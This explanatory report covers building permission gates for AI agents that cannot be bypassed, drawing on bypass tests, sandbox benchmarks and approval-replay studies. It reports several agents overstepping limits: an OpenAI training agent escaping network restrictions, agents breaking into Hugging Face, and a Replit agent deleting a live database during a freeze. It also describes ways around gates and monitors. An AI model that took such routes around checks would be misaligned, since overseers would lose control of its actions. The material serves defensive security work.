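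Li and colleagues ran 1,628 tests of whether requests could get past SpecHarness's checks, and 11 requests did. All 11 came from the 748 tests of alternate paths, the handling of file paths, subprocesses and fallback paths, including four from the 132 subprocess tests. No request got through in the other 880 tests, where the request attempted direct access, was malformed, or carried a permission token that had expired or covered something else.

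The checks worked in 99.3% of tests, but an agent that knew one of the 11 bypasses could have used it every time. Li and colleagues therefore limited their no-bypass claim to paths and surfaces with no unresolved bypass, which left 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements under preventive checks. The other 140 got checks after the fact. Li and colleagues wrote the system and the tests, so there may be bypasses they didn't think to look for.

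Even when each route is very likely to be covered, the system may still have an uncovered route. If each of 100 routes independently has a 99% chance of being covered, the chance that all are covered is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require a chance of about 99.95% for each route.

The routes are often not independent, however, and a designer can take advantage of that. If all 100 routes need the same bank key, the company can cover them all by making sure that only the executor holds it. The company can then spend less effort on checking each route separately. This is the main reason to put credentials in one place.

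The conclusion is weaker when the open route can do less damage. If the nightly job refuses any line above $50, the fraudster can't get $8,400 in one payment, though the agent could add more lines. But an open route can also make the gate's decisions wrong. Suppose the gate allows a payment because the company's account holds enough money, while a second process empties the account by another route. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* considers proving each call safe against every change that any agent could cause during the call. If those changes could include a violation during every call, no call can pass. Cutting off the agent's other routes avoids that problem.

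### Theorem 4.1 and its assumption

Theorem 4.1, Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee that the model cannot get around a refusal by the policy function σ, can look like a proof of the no-bypass rule. The reasoning is short:

1. Suppose that a denied action runs.
2. The gate mediates every action, so it must have computed σ for this one and released it only if the answer was allow.
3. σ is deterministic and contains no language model, so nothing the model writes can change its answer, which is deny.
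4. The gate therefore didn't release the action, which contradicts the first step.

Step 2 assumes complete mediation, and no other step establishes it. The theorem's phrase "no sequence of LLM outputs" covers everything the model could write, not everything an agent could do. It also assumes that those outputs can have an effect only through the gate.

The company with the spreadsheet meets that assumption only for the payment tool, not for payments as a whole. The theorem correctly guarantees that the tool won't pay the fraudster, but the nightly job does. Bhattarai and Vu accordingly limit their claim to tools that the gate mediates.

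Other designs handle the assumption in similar ways. Fatmi writes it as an invariant for every action A with outside effects, where B is the decision function, P the policy and S the current state:

Exec(A) ⇒ B(A, P, S) has been evaluated.

He classes any execution path that skips this step as non-conformant. An auditor can use that rule to identify such a path, but the rule doesn't remove it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* specifies how a gate should decide and issue permission, but explicitly makes no claim of global non-bypassability. It treats whether every path reaches the gate as a property of each deployment.

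*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) proves a non-bypass theorem for programs written in its own language. A program in that language can cause an effect only through an interpreter that checks it, so nobody has to inspect each program for hidden routes. But the theorem applies only inside the language, so a company would still have to account for everything outside it, including the nightly job.

### Automatic permission and bypass

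Under the no-bypass rule, a gate can still allow an action automatically, in a few milliseconds, without a person approving it or noticing. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules come first, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. It also describes the permission levels of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which range from asking about everything dangerous to a mode called bypassPermissions that has no gates. An allow rule and this mode can look identical to the user because the command runs without a prompt in both cases.

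A company can tell whether an action is automatically permitted or bypasses the gate by changing the rules to forbid it. If the action continues after the change, it is bypassing the gate.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies graded permissions to agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. Reading is automatic everywhere. Changes are automatic in the development environment, trigger a notification in staging (where teams rehearse a release) and need a person's approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging, and the gateway refuses them in production. The agents have no network route to the cluster's control interface, so even automatic actions go through the gateway.

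*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. The system lets scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The team has not moved any class of action to autopilot because it first wants evidence that agents can carry out such actions reliably without correction. It has not yet collected any user feedback for that purpose.

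At the default level, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own settings could alter its permissions. It must always ask before submitting a workflow to the shared computers, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. In one case, a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the M87 black hole had failed twice. The agent found from the logs that container images (packages of the software the jobs needed) were missing, and it rebuilt them with the user's approval. The next run completed all 55 jobs.

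These are automatic permissions in the ordinary sense, because each agent's permission mechanism separates actions that require asking first from those that don't. The mechanism does less well on the deletion test, because the agent could still reach the job scheduler if the mechanism were removed. The mechanism is part of the coding agent, and every process in the user's workspace, including the agents, runs with the user's identity and scheduler token. Even with the mechanism in place, a script launched by the agent could present the token directly, unless the mechanism detected what the script was about to do.

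Studio therefore has sensible graded approvals, but they are part of a permission prompt. Thareja and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They want the research facility to be able to trace every job to a user and give an agent no more privileges than that user has, and the shared identity serves both aims. To satisfy the no-bypass rule for submissions, they would have to move the token to a separate program that submits only confirmed workflows.

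### Whether anyone can list the routes

Critics can object that nobody can list every route in a real company, and a famous theorem seems to support them. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a model much like Anderson's matrix of who may do what, but added commands that change the matrix, for example by creating a file or passing on a permission. They asked whether a given user or program could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object. An algorithm can answer this in restricted cases, such as when each command makes only one elementary change, but no algorithm can answer it for every system.

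The proof uses the matrix as a computer's memory and defines commands that leak a permission exactly when the computer's program halts. A method that could always detect leaks would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown to be unsolvable.

The result depends on how freely the rules can be written. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, compares it with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. In their system, now known as the take-grant model, an algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the system's size. The model represents permissions as labelled arrows in a graph, which can change in only four ways. A node with the "take" right over another can copy that node's permissions. A node with the "grant" right can pass on its own permissions. Nodes can also create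 new nodes and remove permissions. The graph can grow without limit, but permissions spread only in these few ways, so an algorithm can trace them.

For a company with agents, this is a reason to limit how agents can gain permissions. An agent whose permissions only the security team can change is much easier to analyze than one that can create keys, schedule jobs and share folders under a patchwork of rules. The 1976 theorem rules out only a single method that works for all systems. For one finished graph, a computer can follow the arrows from every agent and will stop once it has visited every node they lead to. In practice, though, the people who drew the graph may have left out an arrow.

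In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the agents themselves. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the root directory if and only if the program halts. Nobody can decide in advance, for every such agent, whether it will stay within its permissions, and they conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern agents.

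The theorem is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A gate can refuse a request to delete the directory when the agent makes it, without having to predict it. Shi and colleagues also warn that a harmless-looking step can prepare for a harmful one. This is a better objection, but it concerns what the gate checks and doesn't weaken the case for covering every route.

The company can list routes more easily by working backwards from the protected effect. It may be impossible to list everything an agent could do with a shell, but the bank can say exactly which keys and logins it accepts. The company can then ask which programs and people hold them, and what can influence each holder. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* organizes the work by kind of effect, including files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, software packages and delegation to other agents. It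 pairs each kind with a check for a way around the gate. For example, a network request made through a different client program must meet the same policy.

Logs of ordinary use can't replace this work. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that if a harmful effect can occur by an unobserved route, records of the normal route look the same whether or not the effect occurred. The bookkeeping company would learn more from its bank statement, because any payment without a matching approval at the gate came by another route. But this check finds a route only after someone has used it and the money has gone.

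### Cost, emergencies and failure of the gate

Fatmi's timings suggest that the time a check takes is rarely a serious obstacle. SpecHarness adds more overhead. Agents with it used 1.53 times as many tokens and took 1.24 times as long as agents without it. Those figures include checking the results and repairing failures, so they overstate the overhead of a gate alone.

Closing the routes is likely to be a bigger burden than running the checks. Someone has to rewrite the nightly job, the clerk loses a quick way to pay, and the gate will sometimes refuse a legitimate invoice. This may not be worth it for small effects, and the company can leave those off its list of protected effects. It should make that choice openly, because the graph looks much the same whether the company decided not to protect an effect or never got around to it.

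Emergencies need exceptions, and the gate can provide them. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that let blocked work continue through alternatives or policy-authorized exceptions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each human approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments and makes the approval expire, so nobody can reuse it for something else. A company could then approve one urgent payment at midnight without letting the next one through.

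An emergency login that skips the gate is riskier. The no-bypass rule restricts agents, so people may have such a login as long as no agent can prompt them to use it. In the bookkeeping company, the agent could prompt the clerk to use it by emailing that the payment system is down and the supplier needs its money tonight. Fraudsters have long used urgency to pressure human bookkeepers, so the company should expect an agent under a fraudster's influence to do the same.

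The remaining objection is that a universal gate becomes a single point of failure. If it stops working, no action can go through, because a gate like Fatmi's blocks any action it cannot evaluate. For supplier invoices, this usually means a late payment. But blocking is unsafe where delay is dangerous, as with an overheating machine, so a simpler device that works without the agent or the gate should handle the shutdown.

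If an attacker takes over the gate, every protected effect is exposed. Having three separate routes to its bank would not make a company safer, because the attacker needs only one of them. The rule permits several checks in a row. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the cluster checks each change again after the gateway has allowed it. If two checks each miss one bad request in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000, but the second check doesn't help if both rely on the same corrupted register.

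A company can also run several copies of the gate so that one can fail without stopping work, but the copies need a shared record. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others. Each stays within its own limit of one, but together they buy two. *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single permission. Exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. The test kept its record in one program's memory, so it doesn't establish that copies of the gate on separate machines would agree.

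## How agents are kept from reaching effects without the gate

A company can close routes to its bank that bypass the gate one at a time, for example by making the nightly job submit its payments to the gate. It can close many at once by withholding something they all need, such as the bank key, a network connection or permission to write to a file. Each measure leaves a gap, so most systems combine several.

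### Keys, processes, files and networks

If only the executor holds the bank key, the bank will reject any order that the bookkeeping agent's scripts send, because the order won't carry the key. Nobody has to inspect the scripts for this to work. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, applies the same idea to outside services in general. According to NVIDIA, a gateway supplies the real keys, so the agent never receives them.

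The gateway still has to check each request before adding a key. If it adds the key to anything the agent sends, the agent can pay the fraudster without ever seeing the key, and the gateway has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler. A company can also limit what each key can do. *Safe execution*, part of Sema4.ai's documentation for its agent platform, describes tools that receive limited-scope tokens with each run. The platform's own credentials are not on the disk where the agent's code runs, so a script that searches the disk won't find them.

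The executor has to keep its key out of the agent's reach. OpenParallax's *Process Isolation* describes a system for agents that run on a user's own computer. The system keeps the agent and the engine in separate processes, each with its own memory. The agent process holds the conversation with the model and sends proposals to the engine, which contains the gate, the tools, the database and the log. Each agent process receives a random 128-bit token when it starts, and the engine checks the token on the first message so that no other program can pose as the agent. An attacker who took over the agent process would still have to send proposals to the engine to use its tools.

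Separate memory isn't enough, because two processes run by the same user can usually open the same files, including a settings file that holds the bank key.

The operating system can block access to those files. On Linux, OpenParallax uses Landlock, a feature of the kernel (the core of the operating system) that lets a process permanently give up access to files. The agent process does this before it first contacts the engine. OpenShell also uses Landlock. NVIDIA (2026) explains that the policy lists the paths an agent may only read and those it may also write to, and the kernel blocks all others. Nobody can change the lists while the sandbox exists. If the bookkeeping company leaves the expenses spreadsheet off the list of writable files, the agent cannot use it to act through the nightly job, and the company doesn't have to rewrite the job.

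OpenShell also refuses network connections by default. According to NVIDIA, a proxy program handles the sandbox's connections and allows each one only if the destination, the port and the program making the connection all match the policy. The policy could therefore let the agent's main program contact the company's mail server but block another program that the agent started.

wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* argues that file limits and network limits protect only in combination. An agent that can open any connection can send out whatever it manages to read. If the network is closed but the agent can read every key on the disk, a single later gap in the network rules exposes them all.

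The same product can protect one computer much better than another. On recent versions of Linux, OpenParallax restricts the agent's access to files and the network, and its ability to start programs. On Windows, it restricts only the agent's ability to start programs. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's actions. The one in *Safe execution* applies to code that the agent runs, but direct actions such as sending a Gmail message happen in another process, outside the sandbox. A company would therefore need a gate for the email.

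The agent must also be unable to change the gate, its rules or its log. OpenParallax keeps the log in a folder that the sandboxed agent can't read or write. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link. The location matters more than the hashes, because an agent that could write to the log could alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, unless someone had kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

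Hashes also can't reveal an entry that never reached the log. In a system described below, two programs writing to the log at once lost 9.66% of the records, and eight lost 31.32%. A file lock ended the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The bookkeeping company compares its bank statement with its approvals to find payments that bypassed the gate. With losses like these, it would have found legitimate payments with no record of approval and might have learned to ignore such mismatches.

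### Inside the program, beside it or at the network edge

The easiest place to add a gate is inside the agent's own program. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) does this with a line of code that alters the software library the program uses to contact the model. When the model names a tool, the altered library pauses the program, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate checking service and waits. The service allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. *AEGIS* works with 14 agent frameworks. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries whose "or" conditions resembled an attack.

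The checking service receives only what the altered library sends it. Yuan and colleagues make no claim about attacks that bypass the library, such as a direct call to a tool. If the bookkeeping agent gets permission to run a script and the script contacts the bank, the service can check the request to start the script but not the payment.

An agent may also be able to reach the gate's own code. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces the Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies fixed rules to calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Runtime Guard, a security software vendor, quotes a warning from the toolkit's documentation: "The policy engine and agents run in the same process". An agent that runs its own code in that process could in principle switch off the rules. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports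 that the project recommends running agents in separate containers, environments isolated by the operating system.

A gate inside the agent process also can't independently prove that it checked every action, as NHIMG's *What fails when AI agent governance stays inside the agent process?* points out. If it records a thousand checks and no violations, the company still doesn't know whether the agent took other actions that were never checked.

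A gate in a separate process, like OpenParallax's engine, is much harder to tamper with. Its main weakness is that approved commands start outside the agent's sandbox. OpenParallax sandboxes the agent but not the engine, which runs the tools, including the one for shell commands. The gate therefore has to recognize anything dangerous in a command before approving it. A second sandbox around the commands could stop dangerous actions that the gate missed.

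A gateway at the edge of the network can check traffic from every agent in a company, whatever software the agents use. But it can't detect an edit to a spreadsheet on the same computer, and it checks only traffic routed through it. Microsoft warns that agents can call standalone MCP servers directly, bypassing its gateway. According to Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)*, only new MCP tools created in one particular portal go through the gateway during the preview, and only if they don't use a certain kind of managed login. A company could therefore switch the feature on and still have older tools outside it. For its own systems, Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind the gateway and allowing no direct calls. Its security staff also look for network rules that limit outgoing connections, which keep traffic from going around the gateway.

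The table shows how these differences apply to the bookkeeping agent if the gate is the only safeguard, with no sandbox or special protection for keys.

| What the agent does | Gate inside its program | Gate in a separate process | Gate at the network edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the payment tool | checks the payment | checks the payment | checks the payment if the tool's traffic uses the gateway |
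| Starts an approved script that pays with a key found on disk | misses the payment | misses the payment | checks the payment only if all outgoing traffic must use the gateway |
| Starts an approved script that edits a local spreadsheet | misses the edit | misses the edit | misses the edit |
| Tries to alter the gate's code in memory | may succeed | normally fails | fails |

No position covers the spreadsheet. The company needs either to have the operating system limit which files the script can write to or to put a gate on the job that later reads the spreadsheet.

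### How much the sandbox added in Jing's tests

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much a gate and a sandbox each contribute. Jing is an independent researcher and also built the system. A planner drafts each action, a gate returns allow, ask or deny, an executor runs what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The program has 1,635 lines of Python and a policy of 17 rules, so a person can read it in full, as Anderson wanted. An agent can submit either a shell command or a structured request for an operation from a fixed list.

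The 313 test cases consist of:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 dangerous operations in disguise
- 31 attacks on the approval, such as changing a file after the gate has approved it
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Jing finalized the cases before testing any version of the system. The main attack figures come from 117 disguised operations, after excluding five that the command shell would have rejected anyway.

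Jing compared eight variants of the system. The table shows the five that best isolate each layer's contribution. Its attack counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that matches text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full architecture | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
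| Full architecture with a check of file contents before execution | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Checking file contents made no difference here because Jing designed the check for files that change after approval. Another variant accepted only structured requests. Only 18 of the 117 attacks could be put in that form, and the variant let through 22.2% of those, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

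The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the full architecture. A gate that matches text can miss an attack because it has to recognize every way of writing a file's location and every program that can delete the file. The operating system works out which file a command will affect before deciding whether to permit the operation, so most of these variations don't get around it.

Much of the protection therefore came from the layer below the gate. A company that measured the whole system and credited the gate with the 7.7% would badly misjudge what would happen on a computer without the sandbox. The gate and the rest of the architecture still stopped 79 attacks before the sandbox was involved, but the test doesn't show how many of those the sandbox would have stopped by itself.

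Jing's counting method may make the gate look weaker than it would be in use. When the gate returned "ask", Jing counted the action as executed, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. If a careful person had answered instead, some of the 36 attacks might have failed. The same assumption affects the 23.0% false-allow rate Jing reports for the variant with the sandbox. That rate would correspond to 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations, so the 7.7% shouldn't be read as the system's failure rate for dangerous actions in general.

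### The modelled sandbox and the real one

A more serious weakness of the 7.7% is that, for the main results, Jing used a program to predict what the sandbox would do instead of running every case in a real one. Jing then sent 94 of the disguised commands to a real sandbox, on a relocated copy of the system. Only 66 gave a usable test, because the agent refused some of the others, and the rest could not run in the copy, had no effect or gave unclear results.

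Five of the 66 commands (7.6%) had an effect. The closeness to the predicted 7.7% is largely a coincidence, because none of these five was among the five that the program had predicted, and its predicted rate for the same 66 commands was 3.0%. The real test is better evidence than the prediction, though it covers fewer cases.

Three of the five commands deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where it had permission to write. Temporary files that the agent had created made a fourth result unreliable. The fifth command escaped the sandbox by deleting a decoy file outside the workspace, and the system reported no problem. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace, but it blocked deletion only on the disk volume that held the workspace, and the decoy was on another volume. Jing's prediction program treated any file that was protected from writing as also protected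 from deletion.

Jing also ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off. Turning the sandbox off let 45 previously refused commands run, and none changed in the other direction. This is stronger evidence for the finding about the sandbox than the comparison of 30.8% with 7.7%, because it doesn't depend on predictions.

The sandbox also caused the false denials, and the gate itself refused none of the ordinary tasks. The prediction program had refused 11 of the 54, but Jing found that five of these only read files and would have been permitted by the real sandbox. The remaining six make the false-denial rate 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%. The gate allowed writing to the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder, so the gate could approve a task that then failed. A company could remove some of these refusals by giving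 the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders. However, some of the six tasks would have written to protected files and should probably remain blocked.

### Instructions without a gate

For comparison, Jing gave three language models a written instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge 150 of the cases five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. When Jing counted only each model's majority answer for each case, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

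These figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because Jing again counted a request for approval as permission. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, as instructed. If a person had been there to answer, some of the attacks would have stopped there. The models also judged a different sample of cases from the one used for the gate, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

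The answers were also inconsistent. At temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, all five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. Microsoft's test of written instructions found a lower but still substantial policy violation rate of 26.67% on a set of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. The difference between the two studies suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on the cases and the scoring, but neither study supports relying on instructions alone.

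Jing's results come from one author, one computer and one operating system, in a preprint that no other group has reproduced. The tests do not cover cooperating agents, side channels or compromised software suppliers. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere. The ranking of the results is more believable, because the sandbox works on the file itself while the gate mostly works on a description of the command.

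### How to test for other routes

A company can test the no-bypass rule by trying to produce each protected effect without the gate. It first needs a list of the kinds of effect its agents could have. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* provides a useful starting list. The table restates the paper's seven bypass checks as attempts that should fail.

| Kind of effect | Attempt that should fail |
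|---|---|
| Files | Writing through the computer's ordinary file functions or a helper program, outside the gated tool |
| Shell commands | Running raw command text taken from material that an attacker could have written |
| Network requests | Using a different client program to avoid the check |
| Code repositories | Applying a proposed change directly, or reusing an approved one on another version of the code |
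| Stored memory | Relying on a saved note that is out of date or has no record of where it came from |
| Other agents and bots | Passing on copied text so that the next agent treats it as trusted |
| Software packages and automated builds | Causing a change through an installation script or build job without separate permission |

The same paper reports no unauthorized executions in 400 coding tasks, but it counted them at the gate, so the result couldn't reveal a route that bypasses it. Microsoft's toolkit has 992 conformance tests, according to Agentic AI. Such tests check whether software matches its specification, so they are unlikely to find a route that the specification doesn't mention.

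The attempts should take place on a copy of the system with an imitation bank and decoy files. The copy must have no connection to the live system. When Jing first ran commands with the sandbox off, two of them reached the live system over an internal network share and deleted a protected file. A check after each case detected the change, and Jing restored the file and excluded commands of that kind from later runs.

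The bookkeeping company could then run the test as follows:

1. With the gate on, submit a legitimate payment and confirm that it goes through. Otherwise a broken system would appear to be a secure one.
2. With the gate still on, try to cause a payment by every other route on the list. Each attempt should fail or arrive at the gate as a payment.
3. Turn the gate off and try everything again, including the legitimate payment. Nothing should work.
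4. Turn the gate back on with a fault, such as a missing policy file or a log it can't write to. It should refuse every request.

The third step applies the deletion test from the route graph to a working system by turning the gate off. The test doesn't require a clever attacker, because if a legitimate payment still reaches the imitation bank, the agent has a route around the gate.

Gates often pass the first three steps and fail the fourth. Jing's system failed closed in 28 of 32 fault tests (87.5%), but did not refuse properly in the other four. Jing's tests also showed why the first step is necessary. A programming error made two parts of the gate crash on every request, and the system recorded each crash as a denial, so the gate looked stricter when part of it had stopped working. In other runs, some attacks never reached the agent and would have counted as successful defences if Jing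 hadn't noticed. An attack should therefore count as blocked only if the tester has seen it succeed with the protection off.

A developer can automate some of these attempts. OpenParallax tries to read a forbidden file, create one outside the workspace, contact an outside computer and start another program, then reports whether the operating system blocked each attempt. It doesn't test deletion. Jing found a sandbox that blocked writing to a file but let a command delete it. A sandbox with that flaw could pass all four tests, so testers need to try each operation separately.

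Someone also has to act on a failed test. If a computer doesn't support the sandbox, OpenParallax reports this and starts the agent anyway. Its developers chose this so that it would run on older computers and on Windows, and they argue that the gate and the other protections still work. By Jing's figures, which are for a different system, a company that relied on that argument would face an attack success rate of 30.8% instead of 7.7%. If an agent has access to payments, it would be safer for the system to refuse to start it.

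Testing can't cover the clerk in the same way, because she decides whether to act on the agent's email. The company could send her a fake request for an urgent payment, just as many firms already send practice phishing emails. The company needs to repeat the other tests whenever someone adds a tool, changes a permission or installs software, since any of these can open a new route around the gate.

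### The September 2026 incident at OpenAI

Even a company with a large security team can miss a route around its restrictions. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and reached the live internet. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, and that it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried and failed to reach other search engines. It then found a gap in the restrictions and sent its question to a public chatbot.

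In this real case, the permitted way of doing the task didn't work, so the agent looked for another. As far as OpenAI's published account shows, nobody had steered it with a hidden instruction. OpenAI found that the training reward had correctly penalized the behaviour but hadn't prevented it, and decided not to resume training that model.

In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. That delay did little harm when the agent was asking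 a chatbot a question, but a payment would have gone through long before anyone stopped the run.

In August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was raising the security standards of the environments where it trains and tests models, at great cost and with delays to research. The gap in September was in one of those environments.

After the incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks in two independent layers, either of which would have stopped that access, and resumed on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company's new position that it should train frontier models "with no internet access". The agents work with stored web pages instead. Exame notes that the computers are still physically connected because they need some connections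 to operate.

Before resuming, OpenAI ran its own bypass test by telling teams of agents to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software and settings, and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed these problems but accepts that more capable models may find others.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI safety, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

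## When what runs differs from what was approved

Suppose the bookkeeping company has closed every route to its bank except the one through the gate. A payment that nobody approved can still go out, because the executor acts on a proposal some time after the gate has judged it. In substitution, the content changes between approval and execution. In reuse, the executor uses one approval twice. In expansion, the approved command runs as written but has further effects that the approval didn't cover.

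| Failure | Example in the bookkeeping company | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The clerk approves a file of twelve payments, and the agent changes an account number in it before the executor reads the file | Tie the approval to the exact content and check the content again just before execution |
| Reuse | The agent presents Monday's approval for a 4,800-euro payment again on Tuesday, and the executor pays again | Make each approval valid for a single use |
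| Expansion | The clerk approves installing a program that reads PDF invoices, and the installer runs a script that copies other files | Work out the further effects beforehand and confine the program to them |

The clerk may have made a sensible decision in all three examples, given what she saw.

### Tying an approval to exact content

The executor can detect a substituted payment file by comparing hashes. The gate records the file's hash when it approves the file. The executor computes the hash again just before paying and refuses to pay if the two hashes differ.

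UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, works through an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The request names the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. It includes a hash of the questions, so nobody can swap them unnoticed. It also states two preconditions, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. The approval contains the hash of this request, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that identifies the approval. Before publishing, the program takes these steps:

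1. Check that the approval hasn't expired.
2. Compute the hash of the current request and compare it with the approved one.
3. Mark the random number as used, and refuse if it was already marked.
4. Check that the preconditions still hold.
5. Publish the quiz and record what happened.

The fourth step is necessary because the request can stay the same while the situation changes. For example, the clerk might approve a payment of 4,800 euros for an unpaid invoice, and a colleague might then pay that invoice by hand. The request would still have the approved hash, but running it would pay the invoice twice. If any check fails, the program should stop and prepare a new request rather than rely on the old approval.

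The slides also require a person to approve one exact effect, never a goal. They cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform changed a live database during a declared freeze, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze existed only as an instruction, the agent's credential worked on the live system, and nobody had seen the exact change before it ran. Requiring approval of the exact effect would have meant showing someone the change first, though that person could still have approved it.

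Jing, whose gate and sandbox the previous section described, found that it is easy to hash the wrong thing. The first version checked the hash of the request but not of the file the request named. An agent could get approval to run a script and then rewrite the script without changing the request. Jing tried seven ways of altering the content after approval, and two of them deleted a decoy file. In the corrected system, the gate records a hash of the file itself, and both the gate and the executor recompute it before anything runs. None of the seven alterations ran after that.

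In the larger benchmark, adding the executor's check of the file raised the number of altered-content cases blocked from 19 of 31 (61.3%) to 28 of 31 (90.3%). The two versions differed only in this check, so the improvement is good evidence that it works. The exact rates are harder to interpret because the 31 cases also include forged and reused approvals. Also, most of the results are gate decisions rather than real executions.

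If the executor does a last check on a file and then reopens it to run it, someone could still change the file in the short interval between. The executor can avoid this by making its own copy, checking the copy and running that same copy.

### Spending an approval once

A hash doesn't prevent reuse of an approval, because the second request is identical to the first. The executor also has to record which approvals it has already used.

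An early version of Jing's system didn't reliably track which approvals had been used, and it blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. After Jing made approvals single-use, the system blocked every attempt. The flaw had been hard to notice because the log showed an ordinary approval each time, and Jing found it only by presenting a used approval again. In the corrected system, the executor records that an approval has been used. If this were left to a separate clean-up step and that step failed, the approval would remain valid.

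The record also has to survive crashes and simultaneous changes. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes ZTAC, a system for coding agents in which one program, the broker, serves as both gate and executor. While building it, Commey found and closed a gap that let someone replay an old request after the broker restarted. ZTAC now writes each request's identifier to disk before accepting the request, which prevents repeated actions such as paying an invoice twice. The added delay is small, though it accounts for most of the 4 milliseconds that ZTAC's simplest request takes. Another gap involved simultaneous updates to the list of approvals. Without a lock, a reviewer's program working from an old copy of the list could restore an approval that the agent had already used.

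Single-use approvals make honest retries harder. Suppose the executor sends a payment to the bank and the connection drops before the bank responds. The supplier may get paid twice if the executor sends the payment again, or not at all if it doesn't. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* reports a test of a ledger that tracks which permissions have been used. In 10 cases with 29 attempts to use a permission, the ledger rejected 19 attempts, recognized two as retries of the same operation and allowed no duplicates. But the paper doesn't claim that any outside action happens exactly once, because that also depends on the service receiving the request. The bookkeeping company would need to send the bank an identifying key like the one ScopeGate requires, and the bank would need to ignore a second order with the same key.

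### A manifest for values, effect and permission

A matching hash shows that a request hasn't changed since its approval. It doesn't show that the values in the request came from a proper source, or that the separate checks on it all concerned the same action. Igor Santos-Grueiro's system CXI, the subject of *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, requires three kinds of authority before an action can run:

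- Field values. Each protected value must come from a source with authority over that field. An email may supply an invoice number after trusted code has checked it, but that check covers only the invoice number field. The same email can't supply the account number or mark the payment as approved.
- Interpreted effect. CXI authorizes what the receiving system will do with the request. For example, the same file of code changes can have different results on different versions of a project. CXI therefore authorizes the resulting change, including the starting version, the file locations, and the old and new contents.
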